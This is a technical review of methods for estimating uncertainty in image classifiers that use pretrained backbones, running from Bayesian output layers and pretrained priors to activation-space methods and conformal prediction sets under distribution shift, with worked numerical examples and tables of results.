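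To test frozen features, they added label noise by replacing between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random. This should raise aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. They then divided the percentage increase in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage increase in aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means the two are cleanly separated, and a ratio of 1 means they rise by the same percentage.

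| Network | Bayesian head | 10% of labels replaced | 50% of labels replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, trained end to end | low-rank | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| Frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 | low-rank | 1.830 | 0.737 |
| Frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 | full-rank | 0.325 | 0.026 |
| Frozen ImageNet ResNet-50 | dropout | 0.728 | 0.190 |

A low-rank head builds its weight matrix from two thin matrices, so its samples vary in fewer independent ways. (The main text once names a ResNet-18 as the frozen backbone, but the results and the appendix name a ResNet-50.)

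Toure and Stephens go too far when they attribute the difference to the training regime on the grounds that the first two rows use the same dataset and the same kind of posterior. The two networks also differ in architecture, and a full-rank head on the same frozen features separated the uncertainties far better than the low-rank one. On CIFAR-100, even the low-rank head on frozen features had ratios between 0.37 and 0.05. Toure and Stephens describe a Bayesian head for the small network but no distribution over its convolutional weights, so its advantage may come from features fitted to the task.

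The ratio is also sensitive to a small starting value. When half the labels were replaced, the disagreement term rose from 0.0045 to 0.047 for the low-rank head and from 0.039 to 0.072 for the full-rank head. The absolute increases are similar, but the low-rank head's term grew more than tenfold while the full-rank head's less than doubled.

In principle, a Bayesian output layer can separate label noise from uncertainty about its own weights even when the backbone is frozen. In the two-class Laplace example, clean labels give an average entropy of about 0.2 bits and a disagreement of 0.006 bits. If the labels become pure noise, the entropy rises to almost 1 bit, but the disagreement rises only to 0.007. The head's probabilities become more sensitive to its weights, but each image also constrains those weights more tightly, and the two effects nearly cancel.

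### A filtered probit head on DINOv3 features

*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) compares three heads on frozen DINOv3 transformers: a linear probe with temperature scaling, VBLL and a new probit head. The probit head treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It assumes a hidden score, equal to wᵀφ(x) plus noise of variance 1, and the label is "yes" when the score is positive. Given estimates of the hidden scores, fitting the weights is ordinary Bayesian regression. The weights' inverse covariance is again the prior's plus ΦᵀΦ, so the 99-image example applies to this head unchanged.

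The head divides its scores by an image-dependent temperature. Leaving out a small extra term, this is

s(x) = √(1 + φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

or 1.005 for an image at (1, 0) and 1.41 for one at (0, 1). Ordinary temperature scaling is the special case in which s is the same for every image.

Each small training batch updates the distribution left by the previous one. Over 30,000 steps, the same images recur many times, and counting each repetition as new evidence would leave almost no uncertainty. To prevent this, the method adds a small variance q in every direction before each batch. If each batch adds 100 to the inverse covariance in a direction and q is 0.0001, the variance there settles near √(0.0001/100) = 0.001. In a direction that no image covers, the variance grows from 1 to 4 over the 30,000 steps. This helps flag unfamiliar features, but it makes the uncertainty depend on q and the length of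 training as well as on the data.

The table gives results for the Huge version of DINOv3, the largest tested. "Missed" is the share of OOD images that the head accepted when the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Test | Linear probe with temperature scaling | VBLL | Probit head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, accuracy | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Car models, NLL | 0.372 | 0.388 | 0.257 |
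| Cat and dog breeds, NLL | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 0.188 | 0.193 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-10 → street numbers, missed | 3.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, missed | 3.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-100 → street numbers, missed | 27.6% | 25.6% | 17.9% |

VBLL missed slightly fewer OOD images than the linear probe, but its NLL was no lower on any of the five main tasks, which had 37 to 196 classes. The probit head had the best accuracy and NLL on all five tasks and missed the fewest images in all three OOD tests. On CIFAR-100, though, it had the worst NLL of the three heads, so better OOD detection did not guarantee better probabilities on familiar images.

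With the smallest DINOv3 model, the probit head had a higher NLL than the linear probe on three of the five tasks. Marković and colleagues tuned all the methods only on the largest model, which may have affected the comparison. They did not test a convolutional backbone.

Dividing all of an image's scores by the same s(x) can't change which class scores highest. The 4.5-point gain on cars must therefore come from better average weights, and much of the improvement in NLL may too. Confidence depends on both the weights and s(x), so the detection results also mix the two effects. Repeating the OOD tests with the probit head's weights and one fixed temperature would show how much of the improvement comes from the uncertainty.

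## Can uncertainty about the pretrained layers be measured too?

Uncertainty about the pretrained layers can be measured, but only in part. A developer can put a probability distribution on the backbone's weights or on the outputs of its hidden layers, and either method may be sensitive to details that the final feature vector has lost. The published gains are mostly modest, and several of the OOD tests used networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 rather than transferred from ImageNet. A third approach pretrains an uncertainty estimate along with the features. This estimate can identify ambiguous photographs but has not been shown to identify unfamiliar ones.

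### A backbone with a blind spot

Suppose an image consists of just two numbers: x₁ describes the shape of a cell, and x₂ is the amount of a certain stain. None of the 99 training images contains the stain, and all of them are (1, 0). The backbone computes a single feature,

φ(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the head multiplies it by v = 2. With two classes, a score of 2 means a confidence of 0.88.

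A stained image (1, 1) also has the feature 1, the score 2 and a confidence of 0.88. A Laplace or variational last layer can't distinguish it from a familiar image, because the layer's output depends only on the feature. Measuring uncertainty about the backbone could help, since the backbone discards the stain. It can't help if the detail is lost before the image reaches the backbone, as when software shrinks an X-ray and a lesion disappears.

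### A prior centred on the checkpoint

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the checkpoint only as a starting point. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) turned it into a prior that influences the weights throughout fine-tuning. They continued pretraining with a learning rate that rises and falls, saved snapshots of the weights, and fitted a normal distribution to the snapshots. A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 backbone would have about 550 trillion entries, so they kept only each weight's variance and a small number of directions in which many weights vary together.

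This distribution describes which weights suit ImageNet, and more pretraining data would make it narrower without saying anything about the target task. So they multiplied the covariance Σ by a number λ, chosen on held-out target images. With w for the backbone's weights, w̄ for the average snapshot and n training images, the loss for the new task is

n · NLL + (w − w̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w̄) / (2λ) + ‖W‖² / (2s²)

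The last term is the usual penalty on the new head. Suppose two backbone weights vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.01 across the snapshots, and λ is 100. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 0.125 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 12.5. Fine-tuning can therefore change the backbone with little added loss in directions that pretraining constrained only weakly.

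A developer can either minimise this loss as usual, which gives one network, or sample several networks from the posterior. The samplers that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues used add noise to each training step, so the weights keep moving among good solutions instead of settling on one. They averaged the predictions of ten samples from five runs. Building the prior takes about as much compute as 30 passes of pretraining, but developers can share it as they share checkpoints. Sampling then takes about five times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, and each prediction takes ten times as much as a prediction from a single network.

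The table shows the percentage of test images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The backbone was pretrained with SimCLR, which, like MoCo-v2, uses ImageNet photographs without labels. The ensemble averages ten networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

| Target data | Training images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble | Prior, optimised | Prior, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 61.0 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 43.1 |
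| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 41.1 | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 17.9 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 16.4 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 3,000 | 18.9 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 17.1 |

The gains shrink as the number of training images grows. They carried over to CIFAR-10.1, the close replica of CIFAR-10, where sampling with the prior cut the error from 52.0% to 43.0% with 1,000 training images and from 10.3% to 8.8% with 50,000. A version of the prior with the same variance for every weight did worse, so the prior's shape mattered too.

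Sampling with the pretrained prior also gave the best NLL and calibration of the methods compared. Ordinary fine-tuning had a worse NLL on CIFAR-10 than sampling with a prior centred on zero, even though the fine-tuned network was more accurate. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that standard transfer learning can be badly miscalibrated.

### Was the comparison fair to simple methods?

The baselines could probably have been stronger. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues started with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels and trained it on all of CIFAR-100. They report an error of 17.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 17.2% for sampling with the prior. In their ensemble experiments, Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network on the same dataset and got 15.5% without a prior. The two groups used different training recipes, and that difference evidently reduced the error more than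 the prior did.

For small datasets, the comparison lacks a linear probing baseline. Kornblith and colleagues found linear probing at least as accurate as full fine-tuning when there were fewer than about 800 images, and most of the prior's advantage occurs near that range. A prior that keeps the weights close to the checkpoint may have much the same effect as freezing the backbone, as linear probing does.

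The calibration comparison lacks a temperature scaling baseline. The fine-tuned networks trained for 30,000 steps on CIFAR, with 128 images per step. If that schedule also applied to the subsets of 1,000 images, each network saw every image about 3,800 times, which is plenty for minimizing the NLL to make it overconfident. A single fitted temperature might have removed much of that overconfidence.

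The sampling had its own temperature, which controls how far the samples spread. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned it over eight values from 1 to 0.00000001. At 1, the samples follow the posterior. At the lowest value, their standard deviation is 10,000 times smaller, and sampling is hardly different from optimisation. So the amount of uncertainty in the final predictions depends partly on how the temperature was tuned, not just on Bayes' rule.

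### Would the samples disagree about the stain?

The samples could capture uncertainty about the pretrained layers because each has its own backbone. If w₂ varied across samples with a standard deviation of 0.3, that variation would contribute a standard deviation of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the stained image's score, but not to a familiar image's score.

But fitting the prior to training snapshots works against this. The variance across snapshots measures how much a weight moves during training, which is not quite the same as how little the data constrain it. The gradient with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂. If no pretraining image contains the stain either, the gradient is always zero, so w₂ never moves and its variance across the snapshots is zero, even after multiplying by λ. An exact posterior would instead leave w₂ as uncertain as it was before training, since no image provides information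 about it.

In a real convolutional network, every image passes through the same filters, so fine-tuning changes almost every weight at least slightly, and the problem is a matter of degree. It is unclear how serious the problem is, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not test images from outside the target classes.

### Rewarding uncertainty on other images

A prior can also favour weights based on the predictions they produce. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that gives high probability to weights that make the network's predictions uncertain on inputs that differ meaningfully from the target data.

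A simple prior of this kind (an illustration, not their formula) would start from an ordinary prior p₀ and add a reward for entropy on a set of comparison images:

log p(w) = log p₀(w) + κ · (mean entropy on the comparison images) + constant

Variational training, which the previous section described for last layers, would then maximise

E_q[log p(labels | w)] − KL(q ‖ p₀) + κ · E_q[mean entropy on the comparison images]

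The first two terms are the same as before. The third pushes the network towards even probabilities on the comparison images, and κ sets how strongly.

If the comparison images include the stained image and the backbone is trainable, the third term pushes w₂ away from its current value. At w₂ = −1, the stained image has a feature value of 0 and a confidence of 0.5, while familiar images keep a feature value of 1 and a confidence of 0.88. If the backbone is frozen, any change that lowers confidence on the stained image lowers it equally on all 99 training images. So this approach can repair a blind spot only if the backbone is fine-tuned.

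It also depends on who picks the comparison images. If a second stain appeared in none of them, its weight would stay at zero. The "unseen" class in Li and colleagues' experiments had the same limit. Training on outliers in those experiments also reduced accuracy on shifted images, which is worth checking for here too.

On image and text classification, Rudner and colleagues report significant improvements in calibration, detection of new classes, and selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is uncertain. They tested fine-tuned foundation models, so their results are weak evidence about how much an ImageNet ResNet-50 would gain.

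### Uncertainty on the activations

Both kinds of prior require a new round of training. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) presents Gaussian process activations (GAPA), a method that keeps every weight fixed and models uncertainty in the outputs of a hidden layer instead.

A hidden layer first computes a list of sums z and then applies a fixed function such as ReLU to each one. GAPA treats that function as if it were unknown and had to be learned from examples. The developer runs the training images through the network once and stores their values of z. The Gaussian process starts from the guess that the function is ReLU, and the stored examples are outputs of ReLU itself. The guess is therefore right on every example and the examples never correct it, so the average output stays exactly ReLU. The examples only reduce the variance near them. With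 one stored example at distance d from the new image's z, and leaving out a tiny noise term, the variance of each output is

c² · (1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

where c² is the largest possible variance and ℓ sets how quickly uncertainty grows with distance. At d = 0 the variance is zero, at d = ℓ it is 0.63c², and at d = 3ℓ it is almost c². GAPA compresses the stored values into cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest ones for each image.

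The remaining layers carry the variance forward. A linear layer multiplies each variance by the square of the matching weight and adds up the results. A later ReLU keeps the variance of positive values and sets the variance of negative ones to zero. At the output, a larger variance shrinks the logit more, by the same formula as in the Laplace approximation.

Suppose a developer attaches GAPA to the layer just before the feature in the example, where the two outputs are still x₁ and x₂, with c = ℓ = 1. All stored examples are at (1, 0), and the stained image is at (1, 1), a distance of 1 away. GAPA gives both of the stained image's outputs a variance of 0.63. The second output's variance doesn't affect the score because w₂ is zero, but the first output's variance passes through w₁ and the head, giving the score a variance of 4 × 0.63 = 2.5. Confidence for the stained image drops from 0.88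 to 0.80, while confidence for familiar images doesn't change.

This works because GAPA measures distance across the whole layer and assigns uncertainty to all its outputs, including those the later layers use. That uncertainty is essentially a distance score, which the network converts into a change in confidence. If GAPA were attached to the final feature instead, it would measure a distance of zero and miss the stain.

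How far down to attach GAPA is harder to decide than the example suggests. In a small fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing, GAPA detected handwritten digits as OOD with an AUROC of 0.870 on the first layer and 0.973 on the fourth. Early layers retain more detail, but most of that detail also varies widely among familiar images. GAPA sets ℓ to the median distance between training examples, and a small lesion might shift an early layer's activations by only a tenth of that distance, which would produce just 1% of the maximum variance.

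GAPA doesn't change the average logits, so the predicted class stays the same if the developer chooses the class with the highest average logit. The final probabilities can still favour another class, because each logit shrinks according to its own variance. For example, logits of 2.0 and 1.9 with variances of 4 and 0 become 1.25 and 1.9, which makes the second class more probable.

### GAPA on image networks

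The main convolutional test used four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with street numbers as the OOD images. The table gives results for the deepest one, which has 56 layers. The last row is for a Laplace approximation that covers all the weights.

| Method | NLL on CIFAR-10 | AUROC | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.252 | 0.924 | 0.9 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.213 | 0.934 | 1.2 s |
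| GAPA | 0.230 | 0.953 | 3.3 s |
| Variational Laplace, all weights | 0.188 | 0.960 | 364 s |

GAPA detected street numbers better than the last-layer method and needed far less computation than the full method, but its probabilities on familiar images were worse than those of either method. On handwritten digits, it slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.005 to 0.016 in one version.

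Two other image tests used fully connected networks on digits and clothing, and another used a U-Net, a convolutional network that outlines objects, to map uncertain regions in pet photographs. The remaining tests used three non-image regression datasets and LLaMA-3.2, a language model. "Pretrained" in the title means only that the network was trained before GAPA was attached. The CIFAR-10 ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10's own classes, so the experiments don't show how GAPA behaves on a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

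### Letting the last layer reflect earlier ones

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues wanted a method that uses as little computation as a Bayesian last layer but doesn't ignore the other layers. They start with the gradient of the network's score with respect to every weight, which shows how much the score would change if each weight were slightly different. A Bayesian linear model with these gradients as its features gives a good approximation to uncertainty about the whole network. The function that compares two images by their gradients is called the neural tangent kernel.

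In the example, the score is v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Its gradient with respect to (v, w₁, w₂), used as the tangent features, is (1, 2, 0) for a familiar image and (1, 2, 2) for the stained one. With unit variances for the prior and the noise, training on 99 familiar images leaves a variance of 0.01 for another familiar image and 4.01 for the stained one, so the tangent features clearly distinguish the two.

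They are also far too large for a real backbone, with more than 23 million entries per image for a ResNet-50. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues therefore predict the earlier layers' gradients from the last-layer features, using a matrix A fitted by least squares on the training images. The variance becomes

φ(x)ᵀ ( ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹ )⁻¹ φ(x)

This is the ordinary last-layer formula with I + AᵀA in place of the prior covariance I. To save time, they estimate A and ΦᵀΦ from a random subset of the training images. They prove that the error shrinks as the subset grows, and that without subsampling the variance is never smaller than that of the ordinary last layer.

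The compression discards the information that distinguishes the two images in the example. On all the training images, a feature of 1 goes with earlier-layer gradients of (2, 0), so A learns this relationship. The stained image also has a feature of 1, so A predicts (2, 0) for it too, although the true values are (2, 2). Both images therefore get a variance of 0.01. The method can change how much uncertainty a direction in feature space receives, but it still gives two images with the same features the same value.

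Most of its tests used no images, only five small tables of numerical data, a comparison of red and white wines, and a simulated decision problem. The only image network was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The new features raised the AUROC of its Bayesian last layer from 0.88 to 0.91 for street numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100, and cut ECE from 0.046 to 0.029. The standard errors of the AUROC values were between 0.01 and 0.02, so the gains in detection are barely larger than the noise. Averaging several predictions with dropout active throughout the network, a much older method, gave AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.61 and an ECE of 0.013.

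### Can uncertainty transfer along with the features?

A developer who downloads a checkpoint gets pretrained features but no estimate of their uncertainty. Kirchhof (2024), in *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision*, argues that leaving out this estimate loses information. A clear photograph of a penguin and a blurred photograph that might show a seal each become one exact point in feature space, and any model that uses those points gets no indication that the second photograph was ambiguous.

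Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023), in *URL*, built a benchmark for uncertainty estimates that come with a pretrained checkpoint. They trained eleven methods on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 and a transformer, and applied them to eight other datasets without further training. These datasets have different classes from ImageNet, so the predicted class probabilities can't be checked against their labels. Instead, the benchmark finds each image's nearest neighbour in feature space and checks whether the two belong to the same class. It then uses AUROC to score how well the uncertainty estimate predicts which images have a neighbour from a different class.

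The main results average three of the eight datasets: birds, cars and products from an online shop. Two methods did best:

- MCInfoNCE, with a score of 0.569, gives each image a small cloud in feature space instead of a point. Training draws samples from the clouds and pulls altered copies of the same photograph together. An image that could belong in several places gets a wide cloud.
- Loss prediction, with 0.568, adds a small head that learns to predict how large the classification loss will be on each image.

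These results are only a little better than guessing, even though Kirchhof and colleagues chose each method's settings on held-out classes from the same three datasets. A ResNet-50 trained on the target classes reached 0.68.

The entropy of the ImageNet class probabilities did poorly, as did ensembles of several heads on a shared backbone. Performance on ImageNet barely predicted performance elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across all the trained models. Whether cropping a photograph made a model less certain was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.54.

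The other five datasets record how often people disagreed about each image. Models with higher benchmark scores also matched human disagreement better, with a rank correlation of 0.80. This supports Kirchhof and colleagues' own view that the benchmark mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty. The benchmark compares images within a new dataset and doesn't test whether the dataset as a whole is unfamiliar.

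### Pretrained uncertainty heads

*Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, 2024) extends loss prediction, using only transformers. In the earlier version, training the uncertainty head and the classifier caused conflicting changes to the backbone, which made its features worse. The new version freezes the backbone and trains only the uncertainty head. Since the features no longer change, they can be computed once and stored, which made training up to 180 times faster and allowed the use of ImageNet-21k.

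The new head also predicts only which of two images has the larger loss:

max(0, 0.1 − (u_hard − u_easy))

Here u_hard is the head's output for the image with the larger loss. The term is zero once the gap reaches 0.1. The outputs therefore have no fixed scale, and a developer can't read them as probabilities without labelled target images.

The table compares the head with the entropy of the original ImageNet-21k classifier, using the same nearest-neighbour test as before.

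| Dataset | Pretrained head | Entropy over ImageNet-21k classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| Birds | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Cars | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Street numbers | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The head transfers well to datasets that resemble ImageNet but not at all to street numbers. It also does little better than the entropy of the old 21k classifier. The 2023 benchmark found that entropy over ImageNet's 1,000 classes was a poor guide to uncertainty, so the wider range of classes may explain more of the progress than the head does. The head's practical advantage is that it is smaller than the 21k classifier, which has 17 million weights.

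The head is useful for detecting ambiguity. It gave higher values to photographs that people had labelled in more than one way, with an AUROC of 0.701, and its values rose when the researchers blurred or covered parts of an image. Rejecting the most uncertain 10% of cat and dog photographs as queries cut the share of wrong neighbours from 22.8% to 19.6%. These results also qualify the argument in Kirchhof's thesis, because the head's only input is the frozen features, which must therefore contain some information about ambiguity.

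The uncertainty head cannot identify unfamiliar images in its current form. When Kirchhof and colleagues compared its values on pretraining images with those on the unseen datasets, the AUROC was 0.503, where 0.5 is chance. They consider this a success because a head meant for new datasets would be of little use if it rated every new image as uncertain. They also take it as evidence that the head captures only aleatoric uncertainty, with no epistemic component. The result is not quite enough to show this, because photographs of birds, cars and products usually show one object clearly and so may be less ambiguous than the average ImageNet-21k image. Their lower aleatoric uncertainty could offset higher epistemic uncertainty in the head's values.

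A hospital couldn't rely on such a head to detect the stain in the example either, no matter how many photographs it was trained on, because its only input is the final feature.

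## What can prediction sets and abstention guarantee?

Conformal prediction guarantees an error rate, which none of the uncertainty estimates described so far does. It replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that includes the true class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any network, but only on average, and only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. A classifier can also abstain on uncertain images and leave them to a person, with similar guarantees under the same condition. When researchers set thresholds using images from one source and applied them to images from another, both methods usually missed their targets.

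### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the developer trains the network as usual and sets aside n labelled images that play no part in training. Each of these calibration images gets a score, which is high if the network gave the true class a low probability:

s = 1 − p(true class)

For a target of 1 − α, the threshold q is the k-th smallest of these scores, with k equal to (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new image x then contains every class whose score would be no higher than the threshold:

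C(x) = { c : 1 − p_c(x) ≤ q }

With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15, so a new image with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a set of two classes.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. The new image has a score for its true class, even though the developer doesn't know which class that is. If the new image is exchangeable with the 99 calibration images, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set includes the true class whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which happens with probability 90/100. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

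The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes its probabilities, so it holds for any backbone, but a poor backbone produces larger sets. For instance, if a network gives every class the same probability, all the scores are equal and every set contains all the classes. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* reports that prediction sets reached their target coverage with every model tested, and that more accurate models tended to have smaller sets.

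The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. With 99 calibration images, a threshold's long-run coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If many hospitals each calibrated on 99 of their own images, about one in six would have coverage below 87%. With 999 images, the standard deviation is about one point.

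### Coverage is an average

A developer can meet a 90% target while failing badly on a small group of images. If the sets include the true class for 93% of familiar images, which make up 95% of the total, and for only 33% of the rest, average coverage is still

0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 0.90

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained ResNet-34s to recognise seven skin conditions and calibrated the prediction sets on 500 images. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other class, including melanoma. *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which sets with an 80% target included the true class for only 44% of the images in one minority class.

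One remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class from calibration images of that class. A 90% target then requires at least nine images per class, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. If a rare cancer makes up 1% of 500 calibration images, there are only five images of it, so the developer would have to include that cancer in every prediction set. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with enough images to calibrate each class and patient group separately might do better to train on them.

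Prediction sets are also less useful when there are few classes. A two-class tumour classifier can return one class or both, and "both" doesn't help a doctor. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that such a classifier could reach 90% coverage by returning both classes for 90% of images and the wrong class for the other 10%, which would make every one-class set wrong. They therefore warn against treating one-class sets as predictions with guaranteed accuracy, which some medical studies have done.

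### New hospitals and new class frequencies

In the earlier hospital example, a two-class classifier had a confidence of 0.95 on every image and was right on 95% of images from the old scanner but only 50% from the new one. If the hospital calibrates on the old scanner with a 90% target, the threshold is 0.05 and every set contains only the predicted class, so coverage on the new scanner is 50%. Raising the target to 99% would move the threshold to 0.95 and put both classes in every set.

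Mehrtens and colleagues tested a real change of hospital by training networks to find tumour tissue on slides from three clinics, then applying them to slides from two others. The networks were 97.6% accurate and were calibrated on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on new images from the original clinics, but on images from the other two it did so only after recalibration with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that networks including an EfficientNet-B5 became less certain at an outside hospital and produced larger sets, but these still missed their target much more often than at the original hospital.

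The guarantee can also fail when class frequencies change, even if the images within each class look the same as before. Suppose coverage is 93% for benign images and 63% for malignant ones. If 10% of images are malignant, overall coverage is 90%. At a referral centre where half are malignant, it falls to 78%. Mehrtens and colleagues confirmed the effect by resampling their original test images to change the class frequencies.

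### Weighting for a known shift

If a developer knows how the mix of images will change, weighting the calibration images can restore the average. Ryan Tibshirani and others proposed this in 2019. Each calibration image gets the weight

w(x) = p(x | deployment) / p(x | calibration)

and the threshold becomes the smallest score at which the images at or below it hold 90% of the total weight. The new image's own weight counts towards the total as though its score were infinitely high.

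In the example with 93% and 33% coverage, if the rarer group grows from 5% to 50% of images, average coverage falls to 63% without weighting. Weighting counts each image from the rarer group 0.50/0.05 = 10 times and each familiar image 0.50/0.95 = 0.53 times, which brings the average back to 90%. The two groups can still have different coverage. The threshold also becomes less precise, because a few images carry half the weight. By a standard formula, 1,000 calibration images with these weights give about the same precision as 190 with equal weights.

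Weighting can't help if the calibration set has no images from the new scanner, because there is nothing to give more weight to. It helps almost as little if images like the new one are very rare in the calibration set. With 99 calibration images of weight 1, a new image with a weight above 11 accounts for more than 10% of the total weight, so its prediction set must include every class.

Developers also have to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones by their features. If both scanners produce the same feature vectors, this classifier can't separate them and every weight is 1. The threshold then doesn't change, and coverage on the new scanner stays at 50%. The method also assumes that images with the same features have the same class probabilities at both sites. That is false here, because predictions from the same features are 95% accurate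 on one scanner and 50% accurate on the other.

Wildlife cameras test prediction sets under many natural changes at once, including light, background and species. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) used a linear head on a pretrained image model to identify 182 species, and drew 20 familiar and 20 new camera locations in each of 30 trials. On average, ordinary split conformal prediction fell significantly short of its target coverage. The paper also compares several weighting methods, including one that limits extreme weights.

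Another option is to enlarge the sets enough to maintain coverage under any shift up to a given size. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) does this with two settings, one for small changes that affect many images and one for large changes that affect a few. On the same wildlife data, 90% coverage at new locations required sets of about seven of the 182 species, which could still save an ecologist time. But the right settings came from a plot of coverage on the new images, and a developer without labels from those locations would have to guess them.

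### What does the size of a set measure?

An ambiguous image and an unfamiliar one can both produce a set of two classes, so although people often take a large set as a sign of uncertainty, its size doesn't show which kind. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares split conformal prediction with an older and much slower version to look for the epistemic part.

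Full conformal prediction gives the same coverage guarantee without a separate calibration set. For each candidate class c, the developer adds the new image to the labelled data with the label c, refits the model, and keeps c in the prediction set if the model's probability for c is high enough compared with its probabilities for the other images' labels. With ten classes and 400 test images, this takes 4,000 refits.

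Refitting has two opposite effects on the size of the sets. The model learns from more labelled images, which tends to make the sets smaller. But it also learns from the candidate label, which raises that class's probability even when the label is wrong and can make the sets larger. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this second increase formability:

Φ_c = p_c(x) after adding the image with label c − p_c(x) before

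For a Bayesian model, they proved that formability gives the exact variance of the class probability across plausible models:

Var[p_c(x)] = w_c · Φ_c

where w_c is the average probability of class c before the refit. The reason is that adding the label multiplies the weight of each plausible model by the probability it gave to c. Suppose two equally plausible models give c probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with an average of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. After the candidate label, their weights are 0.9/1.4 and 0.5/1.4, so the average rises to 0.757. Formability is 0.057, and 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04. If both models had said 0.7, the label would have changed nothing.

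All the image experiments used frozen ImageNet backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and two transformers. Only a small head was trainable, which made the refits computationally feasible. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, full and split conformal prediction both reached their 90% target, but full conformal prediction produced larger sets when labelled images were scarce, which is when it is usually recommended. The gap shrank with more calibration images or fewer feature dimensions, and full conformal prediction eventually produced the smaller sets. With another common score, which adds up the probabilities of all the more likely classes, split conformal prediction produced smaller sets at every dataset size tested.

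Using the same images for training and calibration saves labels but can sharply reduce coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues trained the head on 100 calibration images from CIFAR-10, then used the same images to set a split conformal threshold, and coverage was only about 49%. The head fits these images better than new ones, so their scores are too low and the threshold is too strict.

Formability also worked as an uncertainty score on its own. It was close to the best existing methods at identifying misclassified images from the familiar source. It detected some kinds of shifted data better than others and was weaker for random noise. The difference in size between full and split sets was a poor score, because counting whole classes discards most of the information. Since the refits change only the head, two images with the same frozen features have the same formability, just as they get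 the same uncertainty from the Bayesian output layers.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

A classifier can also return a single class only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and refer the remaining images to a person, which is called selective prediction. Here, coverage means the share of images that the classifier answers, which is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

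Suppose a classifier makes 80 mistakes on 1,000 images, mostly on those where its confidence is low:

| Images answered, most confident first | Mistakes | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 800 | 20 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8.0% |

With a perfect ordering, all 80 mistakes would come last, and the risk would stay at zero up to 92% coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026) leaves the risk undefined when the classifier answers nothing, because a zero would be misleading.

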